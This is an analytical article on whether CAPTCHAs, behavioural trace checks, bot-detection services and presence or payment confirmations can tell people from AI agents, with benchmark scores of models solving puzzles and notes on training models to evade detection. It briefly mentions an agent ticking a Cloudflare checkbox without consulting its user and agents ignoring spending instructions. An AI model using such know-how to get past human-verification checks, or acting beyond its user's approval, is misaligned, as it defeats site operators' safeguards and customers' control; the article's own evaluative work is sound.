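For o4-mini this gives about 12%, so the model had very little of the skill. But the guessing rate also limits how well the test can separate humans from programs. Humans passed 89.5% of the time, only 4.2 times the 21.4% that a program with no spatial ability would get by guessing. This format can't reach Next-Gen's factor of 14 unless the site requires several passes.

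The human figure is uncertain too. Kharlamova and colleagues tested 60 people on a sample of 70 puzzles with a 30-second limit, and counted a puzzle as passed if at least two people got it right. That is more lenient than scoring one person's first attempt. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a human pass rate of 99.8%.

### What newer models do

The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* presents a pair of models that operate phones, computers and websites, and retests two of the designs:

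| Design | Best score when published | UI-Venus-2 (27B) | Best general-purpose model in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | 5.9% (GPT-5.2, 27 families) | 54.5% (15 families) | 20.4% (Seed-2.0-Pro, 15 families) |
| Spatial CAPTCHA | 31.0% (o4-mini) | 48.6% | 43.8% (Seed-2.0-Pro) |

The Next-Gen scores aren't directly comparable because the retest left out 12 families. But even if UI-Venus-2 had failed every puzzle in those 12, its average across all 27 families would still be about 30%, five times GPT-5.2's score.

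Not every newer model did well. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 2.8% of the Next-Gen puzzles. In the same report, it also passed just 23% of the older Open CaptchaWorld puzzles, so its low Next-Gen score may reflect the test setup as much as the new designs.

Someone abusing a site can choose whichever model passes most often, including a trained one. A customer's delegated agent runs on whatever model its developer has picked, and a general-purpose model may still fail most of these puzzles. The 15 families could therefore remain useful for stopping customers' agents even when they no longer do much to prevent abuse.

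UI-Venus-2 scores 48.6% on Spatial CAPTCHA, which corresponds to solving about 35% of the puzzles without guessing, up from 12% for o4-mini. Passing now raises the odds that a visitor is human by a factor of 1.8, down from 2.9, so it is weak evidence that the visitor is human.

TuringSpace, published in November 2026, better shows what designers can still achieve against the newest models. Its 125 tasks test spatial understanding through clicking and dragging, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. People passed 94.1%, taking about 33 seconds per task. The testers were three of the paper's authors who hadn't built or reviewed the tasks, so ordinary customers might do worse.

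With reasoning set to medium, GPT-6 Astra passed 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon passed 57.9%. Against Astra, a pass multiplies the odds that the visitor is human by about 1.27. If half of the visitors are people, 56% of those who pass will be. (The instructions authorised the models to solve CAPTCHAs, so these scores measure ability.)

This doesn't mean that agents improved from 6% to 74% in a year, because the puzzles are different and were chosen differently. Ding and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play each task once so that they could look for shortcuts, but they didn't choose tasks because it failed them. Their results can be used to estimate how much choosing tasks that way could lower a pass rate. Astra solved 73 of the 125 tasks on all three versions it attempted. If the team had kept only the other 52, without making any of them harder, Astra's pass rate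 would have dropped from 74% to about 38%.

Reasoning helped some models far more than it had helped Gemini 3 Flash on Next-Gen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 29.6% at its lowest setting to 74.4% at its highest, and Astra went from 67.2% to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 30% and 34% at every setting. A puzzle's strength can thus depend on a setting that the website can't detect. Against Sonnet 5.5, the factor falls from 3.2 to 1.3 when the user raises reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest.

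People solved 84.8% of the tasks on all three versions and Astra solved 58.4%, so requiring three passes in a row raises the ratio of the human pass rate to Astra's from 1.27 to only 1.45. If the attempts were independent, the ratio would rise to about 2. Astra tends to be reliable on some tasks and poor on others, so another puzzle of the same kind adds less information than a new kind would.

The remaining failures also show which of the five weaknesses have lasted. In the failed attempts of the three strongest models, misperception was the main cause 57% of the time, and clicking in the wrong place was never the cause. Difficulty turning a decision into an action therefore looks like a poor basis for new puzzles. Puzzles that spread evidence over time held up better. When the player had to step through a series of frames, Astra passed 52.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.7%, while people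 passed 94.7%. Screenshots captured everything in these tasks, so missing animation can't explain the gap. The gap is still small, though, since people passed only about 1.7 times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

### What unlimited puzzles protect against

A program that generates puzzles can give every visitor a new one, which protects against memorised answers. If a site has N puzzles, and an agent has stored the answers to m of them and passes the rest at rate s, its overall pass rate is

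m ÷ N + (1 − m ÷ N) × s

If there are 500 puzzles, the agent has stored answers to 250 of them, and s is GPT-5.2's 5.9%, the agent passes about 53% of the time. With a million puzzles, the same 250 answers barely help, and the pass rate stays at 5.9%. The two handmade Next-Gen families don't have this protection. Together they contributed only 19 puzzles to the test set, so a site would need to replace their puzzles regularly or leave both families out.

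As N grows, the formula approaches s, the agent's skill at that kind of puzzle. Adding more puzzles of the same kind doesn't reduce s. In *CaptchaArena*, training raised a small model's pass rate on unseen puzzles of 20 known types from 11.4% to 71.7%, compared with 94.1% for people.

Ding and colleagues found the same kind of improvement on their harder puzzles. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on puzzles from their own generator, and its pass rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. The test puzzles had different layouts, pictures and objects, so the model can't have memorised them. At least some of the skill carried over to other types of puzzle, because the model also improved on older puzzles that weren't part of its training, from 26.9% to 36.9% on Open CaptchaWorld.

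A generator can therefore help both sides, because it supplies unlimited examples with correct answers. A site could keep its generator private, which would probably slow this kind of training.

Once agents have learned a skill, a site needs new kinds of puzzle to stop them. This is much more work, since every family needs a web page, a generator, clear instructions and tests with people. UI-Venus-2 passed more than half of the puzzles in 15 families in a retest about seven months after the first version of Next-Gen. A site using such puzzles would have to rerun the filter whenever an important model came out and retire the families that no longer pass it. Gemini 3 Flash could attempt the full set for $6.50, but a stronger model may solve puzzles that a cheap one fails, as Claude Opus 4.5's results on the jigsaws showed.

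## Does checking how the answer was produced work better?

In *HLL*, the June 2026 test mentioned earlier, checking the process stopped far more agents than checking the answer alone. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% of one group of puzzles when only the answer counted, and 23.8% when its actions also had to look right. But the test didn't include people, so it can't show how many customers the same checks would turn away.

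### What a process check records

A process check tests how a visitor produced an answer, as well as whether the answer is right. While the visitor works, a script on the page can log the pointer's path, the timing of clicks and keystrokes, the order of actions and the state of the puzzle after each move. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) condenses such logs into 50 measurements of behaviour, including how long a visitor holds down each key and waits before pressing the next.

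Suppose two visitors each move a puzzle piece into the right place. The first visitor's log records many positions along the way, while the second's records only the start and the end. A check of the final position would pass both visitors, but a rule that requires a continuous drag would reject the second.

A website can judge the log by fixed rules like that one, or combine many signals into a risk score and set a threshold. Rules are easier to check for mistakes. A score can use weak signals that wouldn't justify a rule on their own, but it makes it harder to explain to a customer why they failed.

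In HLL, a correct answer with an implausible trace counts as a failure. A real website has other options, such as accepting the answer but trusting the visitor less. Telegraph India's *Websites no longer trust visitors* describes systems that give harder tests to visitors who seem suspicious.

Rejecting the answer could suit a shop that wants the customer to return to the screen, because even an agent that can solve the puzzle would then need its user. But the agent may not realise this, and could get stuck on a real task. Some agents in HLL recognised that an attempt had failed, then refreshed the page repeatedly, resubmitted old answers or clicked in the same places again.

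### Visible puzzles and invisible scoring

HLL's puzzles are visible, and the log covers only the time the visitor spends on them. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile mostly work in the background. According to @IT, both estimate how trustworthy a visitor is instead of setting a puzzle every time. hCaptcha has a mode that shows a puzzle only when the system is uncertain or suspects a bot.

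An agent can't ask its user to complete a test that it can't see. If a shop responds to a poor score by showing a puzzle, the agent can still ask its user for help, but if the shop refuses the order without explanation, neither the agent nor the customer knows what to do next.

Invisible scoring also isn't always a process check, because a system can score the visitor's browser, device and network address without looking at behaviour. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, an undated comparison, puts Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro in this group, and describes reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha as using both device signals and behaviour.

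Agrawal, one of Roundtable's founders, is more sceptical about reCAPTCHA v3. In *Guilty until proven human*, he describes a run in which Operator, a forerunner of ChatGPT agent, pasted its text and moved the mouse in straight lines. Google's system still scored it as human with high confidence. Agrawal concludes that such detectors measure things like cookie history and the reputation of a network address, and that behaviour is irrelevant. This goes further than the comparison he co-wrote or a single example can support. Google could include behaviour in the score but give more weight to whether the browser looks normal.

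### HLL with and without the trace check

HLL has ten types of puzzle. Visitors type distorted text, align a slider, fit a jigsaw piece, click icons or parts of a photograph in order, select pictures by category, choose a missing patch, put swapped tiles back in place, rearrange a board to make five in a row, and solve logic or arithmetic problems. Eight models attempted the puzzles as agents, looking at the page and acting until they submitted an answer or ran out of steps, attempts or time.

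For plain puzzles, success depends only on the answer:

S = 𝟙[ŷ(τ) = yₓ]

Here τ is the record of the attempt, ŷ(τ) is the answer that the agent submitted and yₓ is the right answer to puzzle x. S is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. With a trace check, the formula gains a second condition:

S = 𝟙[ŷ(τ) = yₓ] × V_f(τ)

V_f(τ) is 1 if the trace τ satisfies the rules for puzzle type f, and 0 otherwise. Because the two parts are multiplied, an attempt passes only if the answer is right and the trace satisfies the rules.

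The team also tried the plain puzzles on cluttered pages and made harder versions of five types. Eight types have trace checks. All figures are average success rates:

| Model | Plain, 10 types | Cluttered page, 10 types | Harder, 5 types | Plain, the 8 types with checks | Trace check, same 8 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
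| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6's drop from 90% to 62% understates the effect of the harder puzzles, because the five puzzle types with harder versions were among its best. It averaged about 98% on the plain versions of those five.

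Even so, the trace checks lowered Opus's score more than the harder puzzles did. They also moved Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been well behind Opus, into first place. If the models found the right answers as often as before, the checks accepted about 63% of Gemini's correct answers, 40% of GPT-5.4's and 27% of Opus's.

These rates aren't quite the same measure as the earlier pass rates, which count only first-attempt successes. HLL allows a fixed but unstated number of attempts per puzzle and has a 20-minute time limit. Agents might score lower at a shop that allows one attempt and two minutes.

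### Is it the model or the mouse?

The rules differ by puzzle type, and so do their effects. The arrows run from success without the check to success with it:

| Puzzle type | What the trace has to show | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | A continuous drag | 98% → 10% | 92% → 48% | 69% → 0% |
| Jigsaw | A continuous drag | 98% → 30% | 77% → 13% | 96% → 19% |
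| Photograph targets in order | Clicks without implausible regularity | 97% → 9% | 86% → 51% | 44% → 39% |
| Icons in order | Clicks without implausible regularity | 56% → 20% | 28% → 20% | 25% → 11% |
| Pictures by category | Real selections, no repeated wrong pattern | 98% → 21% | 73% → 39% | 98% → 52% |
| Missing patch | A real selection, no repeated wrong choice | 98% → 40% | 73% → 50% | 97% → 21% |
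| Tile restoration | Real swaps that follow the rules | 97% → 0% | 54% → 50% | 37% → 50% |
| Board | Real moves that follow the rules | 63% → 60% | 88% → 90% | 62% → 19% |

A language model chooses an action, such as dragging from one point to another, and software carries it out in the browser. On the slider, the model decides where the piece should go, but the software may determine whether the page records a smooth movement or a jump. Some of the fall on the slider and jigsaw may therefore come from HLL's action interface, which a developer could change without improving the model.

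Other rules depend more on the model's own decisions. For example, a model that keeps choosing the same wrong pictures will do so no matter what software moves the pointer. The rules for tiles and boards only require legal moves that the page can record, so the movement doesn't have to look human either.

That makes Opus's result on the tile puzzle hard to interpret. Without the check it restored 97% of the pictures, presumably by making legal swaps, and with the check it scored zero. A mismatch between its actions and the events the page logged would explain this at least as well as a lack of skill. Gemini's score on the same puzzle hardly changed when the check was added.

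The scores are also quite noisy. Under the formula, adding a condition can't turn a failure into a success, so a trace check should never raise a score. Yet GPT-5.4 rose from 36.5% to 50.25% on the tiles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 15% to 40% on the missing patch. This suggests the team compared separate runs. The paper doesn't report how many puzzles each score covers. Opus's average fell by 64 points, which is probably too much for noise to explain, but the small gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 with the checks on means little.

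HLL also leaves out much of what commercial systems do. It describes itself as a controlled simulator that doesn't reproduce the full bot detection on live websites, so its results apply to the rules it tests, not to process checks in general.

### The missing human score

HLL reports no results for people, with or without the trace checks. A person who drags a piece by hand should usually pass a check for continuous movement. But a person might fail other checks by repeating a wrong choice after misreading the instructions, or by using a touchscreen when nobody tested the rule on one.

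The value of the check depends on those mistakes. Let h be the share of people who answer correctly, u the share of their correct answers that the check rejects, and a the agents' success rate with the check on. A pass then multiplies the odds that the visitor is human by

h × (1 − u) ÷ a

These factors assume that 95% of people answer correctly. Without trace checks, the factor is 1.08 against Opus, the strongest model on plain puzzles. With trace checks, Gemini is the strongest model, and the factor against it is about 2.1 if the checks never reject a correct human answer, or 1.7 if they reject one in five.

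The checks help, but passing these puzzles still isn't strong evidence that a visitor is a person. If half of the visitors are people and the checks never mistake a person for an agent, only about 68% of those who pass will be people. The type of puzzle also matters. Gemini passed the board puzzle 90% of the time with the check on, so a website would learn almost nothing from a pass.

A site can loosen its rules so that they stop fewer customers, but then more agents get through. To find a good setting, it would have to test agents and people on the same pages under the same rules. The people tested would have to include some on phones and some who navigate with a keyboard.

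### Signs of a person

In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared 97 people with agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same pages. The 30 short tasks came mostly from cognitive psychology and included two kinds of picture-grid CAPTCHA. People and agents did about equally well on the CAPTCHAs, but they clicked the squares in different orders and switched between rows and columns differently.

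This bears on the question that HLL leaves open. In both tests, software turned the model's choices into clicks. But the order in which an agent visits the squares comes mainly from the model, so a better mouse driver wouldn't change that order.

The team then trained a classifier for each task to tell people from agents by how they worked. It measured each classifier by its AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the 13 tasks where people and agents scored about the same, the average AUC was 0.88 using the process and 0.55 using only the result.

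With an AUC of 0.88, a shop could still miss many agents. If the scores of people and agents form two bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people would catch about 51% of agents, and one that wrongly flags 1% would catch about 25%. Checking only the result would catch about 7% of agents while wrongly flagging 5% of people. Adding a second task that gave equally good and independent evidence would raise the 51% to about 76%, but it would take more of the customer's time.

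Training can also narrow the difference. The team tested Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human decisions, on three tasks that could be presented as text. A classifier mistook Centaur for a person in 44% of runs, compared with at most 20% for any general-purpose model. Retraining the classifier might help, since it hadn't seen Centaur before.

Rmus and colleagues measured the remaining differences from people in standard deviations, averaged over the features of each task. The difference was 1.07 to 1.65 for the general-purpose models and 0.44 for Centaur. Training aimed at the measured features reduced it to 0.22 for other models, but it was 0.66 on tasks they hadn't trained for. A site that varied its tasks might therefore stay effective longer than one that checked a fixed list of signs. These three tasks involved choices in text, so they don't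 show how easily a model could learn to imitate human movement.

Three of the four authors work at Proof of Human, a company that sells detection of this kind. *FP-Agent*, from the University of California, Davis, supports the main finding. Wang and colleagues built a website and had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the students, and often one agent from another. For instance, some agents pasted whole passages, and some repeatedly deleted and retyped their text.

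The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. But the classifier had the advantage of learning from other visits by the same agents to the same pages, whereas Cloudflare has to judge unfamiliar visitors on millions of sites. The students used their own computers, which makes the test more realistic, but undergraduates are a narrow sample of a shop's customers. The result shows that agents leave detectable signs, but not how well a commercial system would find them in a new agent or avoid mistaking a new customer for an agent.

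### Detection systems against agents

Roundtable's comparison covered reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, Turnstile, FingerprintJS Pro and its own product, also called Proof of Human. Roundtable tested each system on 150 sessions, split equally between simple scripts, tools that automate a real browser and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, with Roundtable's product highest, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, then FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile. hCaptcha's result is an upper bound because Roundtable counted any session where hCaptcha showed a puzzle as detected unless an AI agent solved it, and many agents refuse to try.

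Roundtable has an interest in showing that its rivals miss agents, and its choice of tasks, agents and thresholds could affect the ranking. But *FP-Agent* also suggests that Cloudflare's systems miss most agents, and it comes from a team with no product in the comparison. Turnstile's low ranking also makes sense if Turnstile mostly checks the device and network, because AI agents operate real browsers. One agent clicked through a Cloudflare checkbox in July 2025.

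hCaptcha uses a different measure for its own performance. In February 2026, hCaptcha claimed that it regularly sees reductions of 70–90% in total attack volume, and that differences between models and people will stay useful for detection for years. The first figure doesn't show how many AI agents it stops. Attack volume can include large numbers of simple scripts, and a system could stop most of those while missing nearly all AI agents. A shop should ask for the detection rate on the kind of visitor that worries it.

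Roundtable's averages can hide the same weakness, since a system that caught every simple script and nothing else would have scored 33%. Even reCAPTCHA v3, one of the better systems overall, didn't flag ChatGPT agent when the agent filled in a sign-up form.

Roundtable ran the bots and agents in their default configurations, so a high detection rate doesn't show how well a detection system would work against someone who tries harder to hide them.

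Roundtable also acknowledges that it didn't measure how often the systems flag people by mistake. The detection rate alone isn't enough to work out how likely a flagged visitor is to be an agent. If a system flags a fraction d of agents and f of people, a flag multiplies the odds that the visitor is an agent by d ÷ f. If d were 70%, f were 5% and one visitor in ten were an agent, about 39% of flagged visitors would be people. If f were 1% instead, about 11% would be.

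### When the agent uses the customer's own browser

Background signals are least helpful when an agent works in its user's own browser, as Claude's Chrome extension and Perplexity's Comet do. The agent then has the user's home network address and cookies from months of the user's own browsing, so a site can't use either to tell the agent from the user.

A home network address or an old login cookie is about equally likely to come from a customer or the customer's agent, so it barely changes the odds that the visitor is human, and adding more such signals doesn't help. A system that relies heavily on them may even rate the agent as more trustworthy because the customer has a good record.

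This arrangement is common. HUMAN Security reports that Comet accounted for 47.6% of the agent traffic it observed in June 2026. The true share of such agents could be higher or lower, because bot-detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature, and so miss automated browsers that look like a person's (Fortune, 2026).

For now, behaviour changes when an agent takes over from a person. The classifier in *FP-Agent* could recognise an agent from short stretches of activity. A shop could watch for a change in typing and scrolling during a visit, then ask for the customer before accepting payment. That would be better than judging the whole session at once, because the customer may have chosen the shoes by hand and left only the checkout to the agent.

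But people don't always type and scroll like the students in a study. A customer who pastes a password or lets the browser fill in an address also enters text without normal keystrokes. The shop would sometimes interrupt customers who weren't using an agent, and it would miss agents whose developers had made them type differently.

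## Can proof that a person is present replace the puzzle?

Proof of presence can replace the puzzle in some places, because an agent can't satisfy a request for a phone or a fingerprint just by becoming more capable. But most such requests show only that someone responded. A shop that wants the customer to decide about a purchase needs a response specific to that purchase.

### Testing what the agent lacks

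A presence check requires evidence that a person is there, such as a code scanned with a phone. Puzzles and process checks test what a visitor can do, and agents can learn to do more. A presence check instead depends on something outside the software. Zhen and Hamilton argue that software can't affordably fake "a unique human interacting with a unique piece of hardware".

An agent can't get a phone by reasoning, but its operator can buy one or pay someone who has one. The useful measure of this kind of check is therefore the price of passing it, which depends on the cost of phones and labour. A better model doesn't change that price much, whereas new models have learned to solve some puzzles within months.

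The price of a phone hardly matters for a delegated agent, because its user already has one. The agent only has to ask the user to complete the check, but this leaves it less discretion than ChatGPT's agent had when it ticked Cloudflare's checkbox without consulting anyone.

Not having something it needs can also hold up a persistent agent that has no user to ask, as happened when Claude Mythos 5 was searching for a phone number.

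### Google's QR code, step by step

Google launched its QR-code challenge in April 2026 as part of Fraud Defense. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list it as a preview feature from 24 July.

A website's own rules determine when a challenge appears. They can use the risk score and the visitor's network address, network operator or browser label. A rule triggers a picture puzzle by default. To use QR codes, a website has to ask Google to add it to an allowlist, according to Google Cloud. Heise's *Instead of picture puzzles* gives the example of a QR code that appears during checkout for a risky order.

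The challenge then runs as follows, based on the steps that Google Cloud documents:

1. The browser shows a QR code.
2. The customer scans it with a phone.
3. The phone runs the verification in its trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that ordinary apps can't tamper with. Android phones have the necessary software built in. iPhones use an App Clip, a small program that runs without a full installation.
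4. On Android the customer presses "Confirm verification" and then "Done". On an iPhone the customer presses only "Done".
5. The website receives a response token and asks Google to assess it.

The third step relies on device attestation, in which a phone proves facts about itself to a distant server. In a typical scheme, the phone holds a private key k in protected hardware. The server sends a random number n, and the phone returns a report R on its own condition with a signature:

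σ = Sign(k, n ‖ R)

The symbol ‖ means the phone joins the two pieces before signing them. The server checks the signature with the matching public key. Because n is new each time, nobody can reuse an old response.

Google hasn't published the QR challenge's messages at this level of detail. Kushnir (2026), in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, identifies the Android part as the Play Integrity API, an existing Google service that lets apps check the phone they run on. Google's descriptions of the QR challenge don't name that service. If Kushnir is right, the report mainly concerns the phone. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes a verdict on whether an app is running on a genuine certified Android device, not on who is holding the device.

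The evidence of a person therefore comes from the scan and the button press. Zhen and Hamilton claim more, calling the result a "high-assurance attestation that a unique human is present". Protected hardware can attest to the phone directly, but it can only suggest that a person is using it, and that it is a different person each time.

The website receives confirmation that someone completed the challenge, along with Google's risk assessment. Business Today's *Google wants you to scan QR code to prove you're human online* (2026) found no indication that details from the phone reach the website. In the documented steps, the phone doesn't show the customer a cart or a price, so someone who scans the code at checkout confirms only "verification", not any details of the order.

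Even so, the QR code works well for a handover. A customer who has taken over an agent's browser on a laptop can scan the code from the screen, and the agent can't press the button on the phone. But when the browsing happens on the phone, Google replaces the code with a button that starts the verification on the same device. If an agent running on the phone can press that button too, a person may not have to respond. Google doesn't seem to have explained how it handles this case.

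### Google's claims and the missing evidence

Zhen calls the challenge "AI-resistant" and says Google designed it to make automated fraud "economically unviable". The launch post gives no pass rates for people or agents and doesn't estimate what an attack would cost. It reports a 51% average reduction in account takeovers, but attributes that to Fraud Defense's combined assessment of risk across a customer's visit and gives no separate figure for the QR code. No independent test of the challenge seems to be public.

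The first claim is plausible for an agent working alone, since software without a phone can't scan anything. The second depends on how often an attacker can reuse a phone. If a phone costs D and lasts for n passes, and each response costs w in labour, then

cost per pass = D ÷ n + w

Kushnir says a compliant Android phone costs about $30, but gives no source. Suppose a paid responder costs 2 cents per scan (an invented figure). If Google blocked each phone after one pass, a pass would cost $30.02. At 100 passes per phone, each would cost 32 cents, and at 10,000, each would cost 2.3 cents, most of it for labour.

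A strict limit on the number of passes from each phone would make some kinds of fraud "economically unviable", but not others. Someone who creates free email accounts worth 5 cents each would need more than 1,000 passes from every phone to make a profit, so the limit would ruin that business. A scalper who makes $100 on each console could buy a new $30 phone for every purchase and still profit, since 10,000 consoles would require $300,000 of phones and bring in $1 million.

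Google hasn't published a limit on how many times one phone can pass. To enforce a limit, it would have to recognise phones that had passed before, and critics object to that kind of recognition.

Google is testing a second presence check, in which the visitor performs gestures such as a wave in front of a webcam and Google analyses the video (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA*). The system extracts 21 coordinates for the hand's knuckles, according to Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification*.

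This check is meant to confirm that a person is physically present, but Google receives a video. Unless something also verifies that the video came from a real camera, the check has to distinguish real video from generated video, and better models could make that harder. This check is therefore closer to the old puzzles than the QR code is, although both are presence checks.

### Passkeys and fingerprints

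A passkey replaces a password. When a customer creates one, their device generates a pair of keys for that website and gives the website the public one. To log the customer in later, the website sends a random number. The device asks for a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, then uses the private key to sign the number together with the website's address and a record of what the user did.

In that record, the device can report that someone was present, for instance because they touched a security key, or that it also verified the user with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The fingerprint never leaves the device.

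A passkey gives a shop more information than a scanned QR code does, because it is tied to a particular account. A stranger with a certified phone can pass the QR code check, but can't produce the signature for someone else's account without a device or password manager that holds the key. The shop still can't be certain that the account holder responded. A relative may know the PIN, and some passkeys are stored in ordinary software, which the shop has to trust to report the gesture correctly.

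Passkeys also do little to stop fake sign-ups. Even if a service requires a passkey for each new account, a program that imitates the necessary device could create thousands of them, unless the service also demands attestation.

An ordinary passkey signature also doesn't show that the customer approved a purchase. The customer may have touched the sensor only to log in, and the agent can then shop. A web standard called Secure Payment Confirmation narrows this gap by having the browser display the shop and the amount, which the device then includes in what it signs.

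### Confirming the purchase itself

3-D Secure is the system that card networks use to check online payments with the customer's bank. The shop sends the bank the amount and other details of the order. The bank estimates the risk and either lets the payment through or requires the customer to confirm it, often in the bank's app. This confirmation is called step-up confirmation because the bank demands stronger evidence only when it has reason to.

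Where European payment rules require strong authentication of an online payment, the bank has to tell the customer the amount and the recipient, and the customer's approval is valid only for those. An agent therefore can't get approval for $80 and then use it to pay $180.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies the same idea to purchases by agents. In the version that Google first published, the user signs a "mandate", a digital record of what the agent may buy. There are two main cases:

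- If the user is present, the shop prepares the final cart and the user signs it. This is a cart mandate.
- If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance, with limits such as a type of product, a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent then chooses within those limits.

A signature on a cart has roughly this form:

σ = Sign(k, shop ‖ items ‖ total ‖ expiry)

If the agent swaps an item after the user signs, the signature no longer matches the cart and the payment system can reject the purchase. But Zhen and Hamilton warn that such protocols need additional safeguards against attack.

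| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| QR code | Someone with an accepted phone responded | Who they were, and what they wanted |
| Passkey | Someone could unlock a key for this account | Whether they approve of this order |
| 3-D Secure, when the bank asks | Someone the bank accepts as the cardholder approved this amount to this shop | Whether the cart holds the right goods |
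| AP2 cart mandate | The user's key signed this cart at this price | Whether the user read it |
| AP2 intent mandate | The user agreed to certain limits beforehand | Whether they would have chosen this item |

Suppose a customer asks an agent for running shoes under $80, and the agent puts a $180 pair in the cart. If the check is a QR code, the customer scans it, the phone shows nothing about the shoes, and the order goes through. A fingerprint check at login wouldn't catch the mistake either. With 3-D Secure, the bank's app shows $180 and the name of the shop, so the customer can refuse. But if the agent had picked a $75 pair in the wrong size, the app would show nothing wrong. A cart mandate that lists the size would give the customer a chance to catch that mistake.

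The user gets the decision back only when they have to confirm a particular transaction. The other checks bring the user back to a screen, but the user can answer them honestly without knowing what the agent is about to buy.

The benefit is lost if the bank skips the check because it thinks fraud is unlikely. For example, an agent might ignore its instructions and buy an expensive pair of shoes from a shop where the customer often buys. The bank may not suspect fraud, so the payment goes through without the customer being asked to confirm it. A shop can request a check for every agent purchase, but the bank may still decide that none is necessary.

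A cart mandate gives little protection if users see only the agent's summary, so they should see the shop's signed cart in software that the agent can't alter. A code that the bank sends by text message is weaker evidence that the customer is present if the agent can read the customer's messages. Approval fatigue affects requests for a signature as much as any other request.

Transaction confirmation can't replace puzzles everywhere, because many pages that need protection, such as online polls, free sign-up forms and catalogues that scrapers target, have no transaction to confirm. It also does little against scalpers, who are willing to approve all 10,000 of their purchases. A shop facing scalpers needs to limit how much each person can buy, which requires evidence about identity or uniqueness.

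### People who are paid or deceived

Google Cloud warns that click farms, which employ people to respond in bulk, can get around picture and audio challenges. Those workers can also use phones, so moving the check to a phone doesn't stop them. The move is probably still worthwhile because it slows them down and adds equipment costs.

A deceived responder is harder to price, because the attacker doesn't pay them. Someone may scan a code or press a button in the belief that they are doing one thing when the response serves another. How well a check resists this depends on what it shows and what the response is good for:

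- The QR challenge gives a victim little to examine, since a request to confirm verification looks much the same whatever it is for.
- A passkey works only with the website that created it, so a lookalike site can't collect a usable signature. This protection doesn't depend on the customer noticing anything.
- A payment confirmation shows the amount and the recipient, so an attentive customer can refuse. Scammers do persuade people to approve payments that they have read, however, usually with a story about why the payment is urgent.

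If a machine operates the device, nobody has to be present. Kushnir argues that bot operators could automate the scanning cheaply, though he reports no test. Any hardware attestation has the same weakness, because a phone is genuine whatever is pressing its screen. Requiring a fingerprint or facial recognition would make automation harder. The steps Google documents include scanning and a button press, but neither of these checks.

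### The objections, and what Google has answered

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from Google's competitors. Kushnir's post is on the website of Private Captcha, which sells a proof-of-work test, and recommends that test as the alternative. It also dates the launch of Fraud Defense to May instead of April. Friendly Captcha, another rival, published *Google Cloud Fraud Defense*, which stresses that the phone's check matters more than the code. The companies' commercial interest doesn't make their objections wrong, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that doesn't sell a CAPTCHA, makes several of the same ones.

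**Exclusion.** On Android the challenge requires a recent version of Google Play Services, Google's proprietary background software. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) objects on EFF's behalf that companies will be able to block people who run versions of Android without Google's software, who often do so to avoid trackers and advertising. Financial Express' *Google QR CAPTCHA controversy explained* goes further and says these users will be unable to use banks, shops and government services that adopt the system.

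That overstates the current situation. Google describes the phone check as experimental and offers picture and audio puzzles to anyone who can't complete it. In Xataka's *Seleccionar todos los semáforos ya no es suficiente*, a reporter who encountered the code on an ordinary website confirmed that the picture option was available.

But this answer weakens the claim that the challenge is AI-resistant. If any visitor can switch to a picture puzzle, an attacker can choose whichever test is easier, and models can already solve many picture puzzles. Google could give harder puzzles to visitors who switch, or treat them as riskier, but the harder the alternative is, the more the exclusion matters. Google probably can't keep an easy way around the phone and also get the full protection of requiring one.

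**Dependence on one company.** The GrapheneOS project, which makes a privacy-focused version of Android, argues that Google's control over reCAPTCHA lets it require an iPhone or a certified Android phone for much of the web. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) reports this argument and says that neither Google nor Apple had responded publicly by 10 May. The project has a stake in the matter because Google's phone checks reject its system.

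The allowlist limits that power for now. Existing customers became Fraud Defense customers automatically, but according to Google's release notes, this didn't change what reCAPTCHA already did. The worry is what happens if Google opens the QR code to every website, because Google protects more than 14 million domains, according to Zhen.

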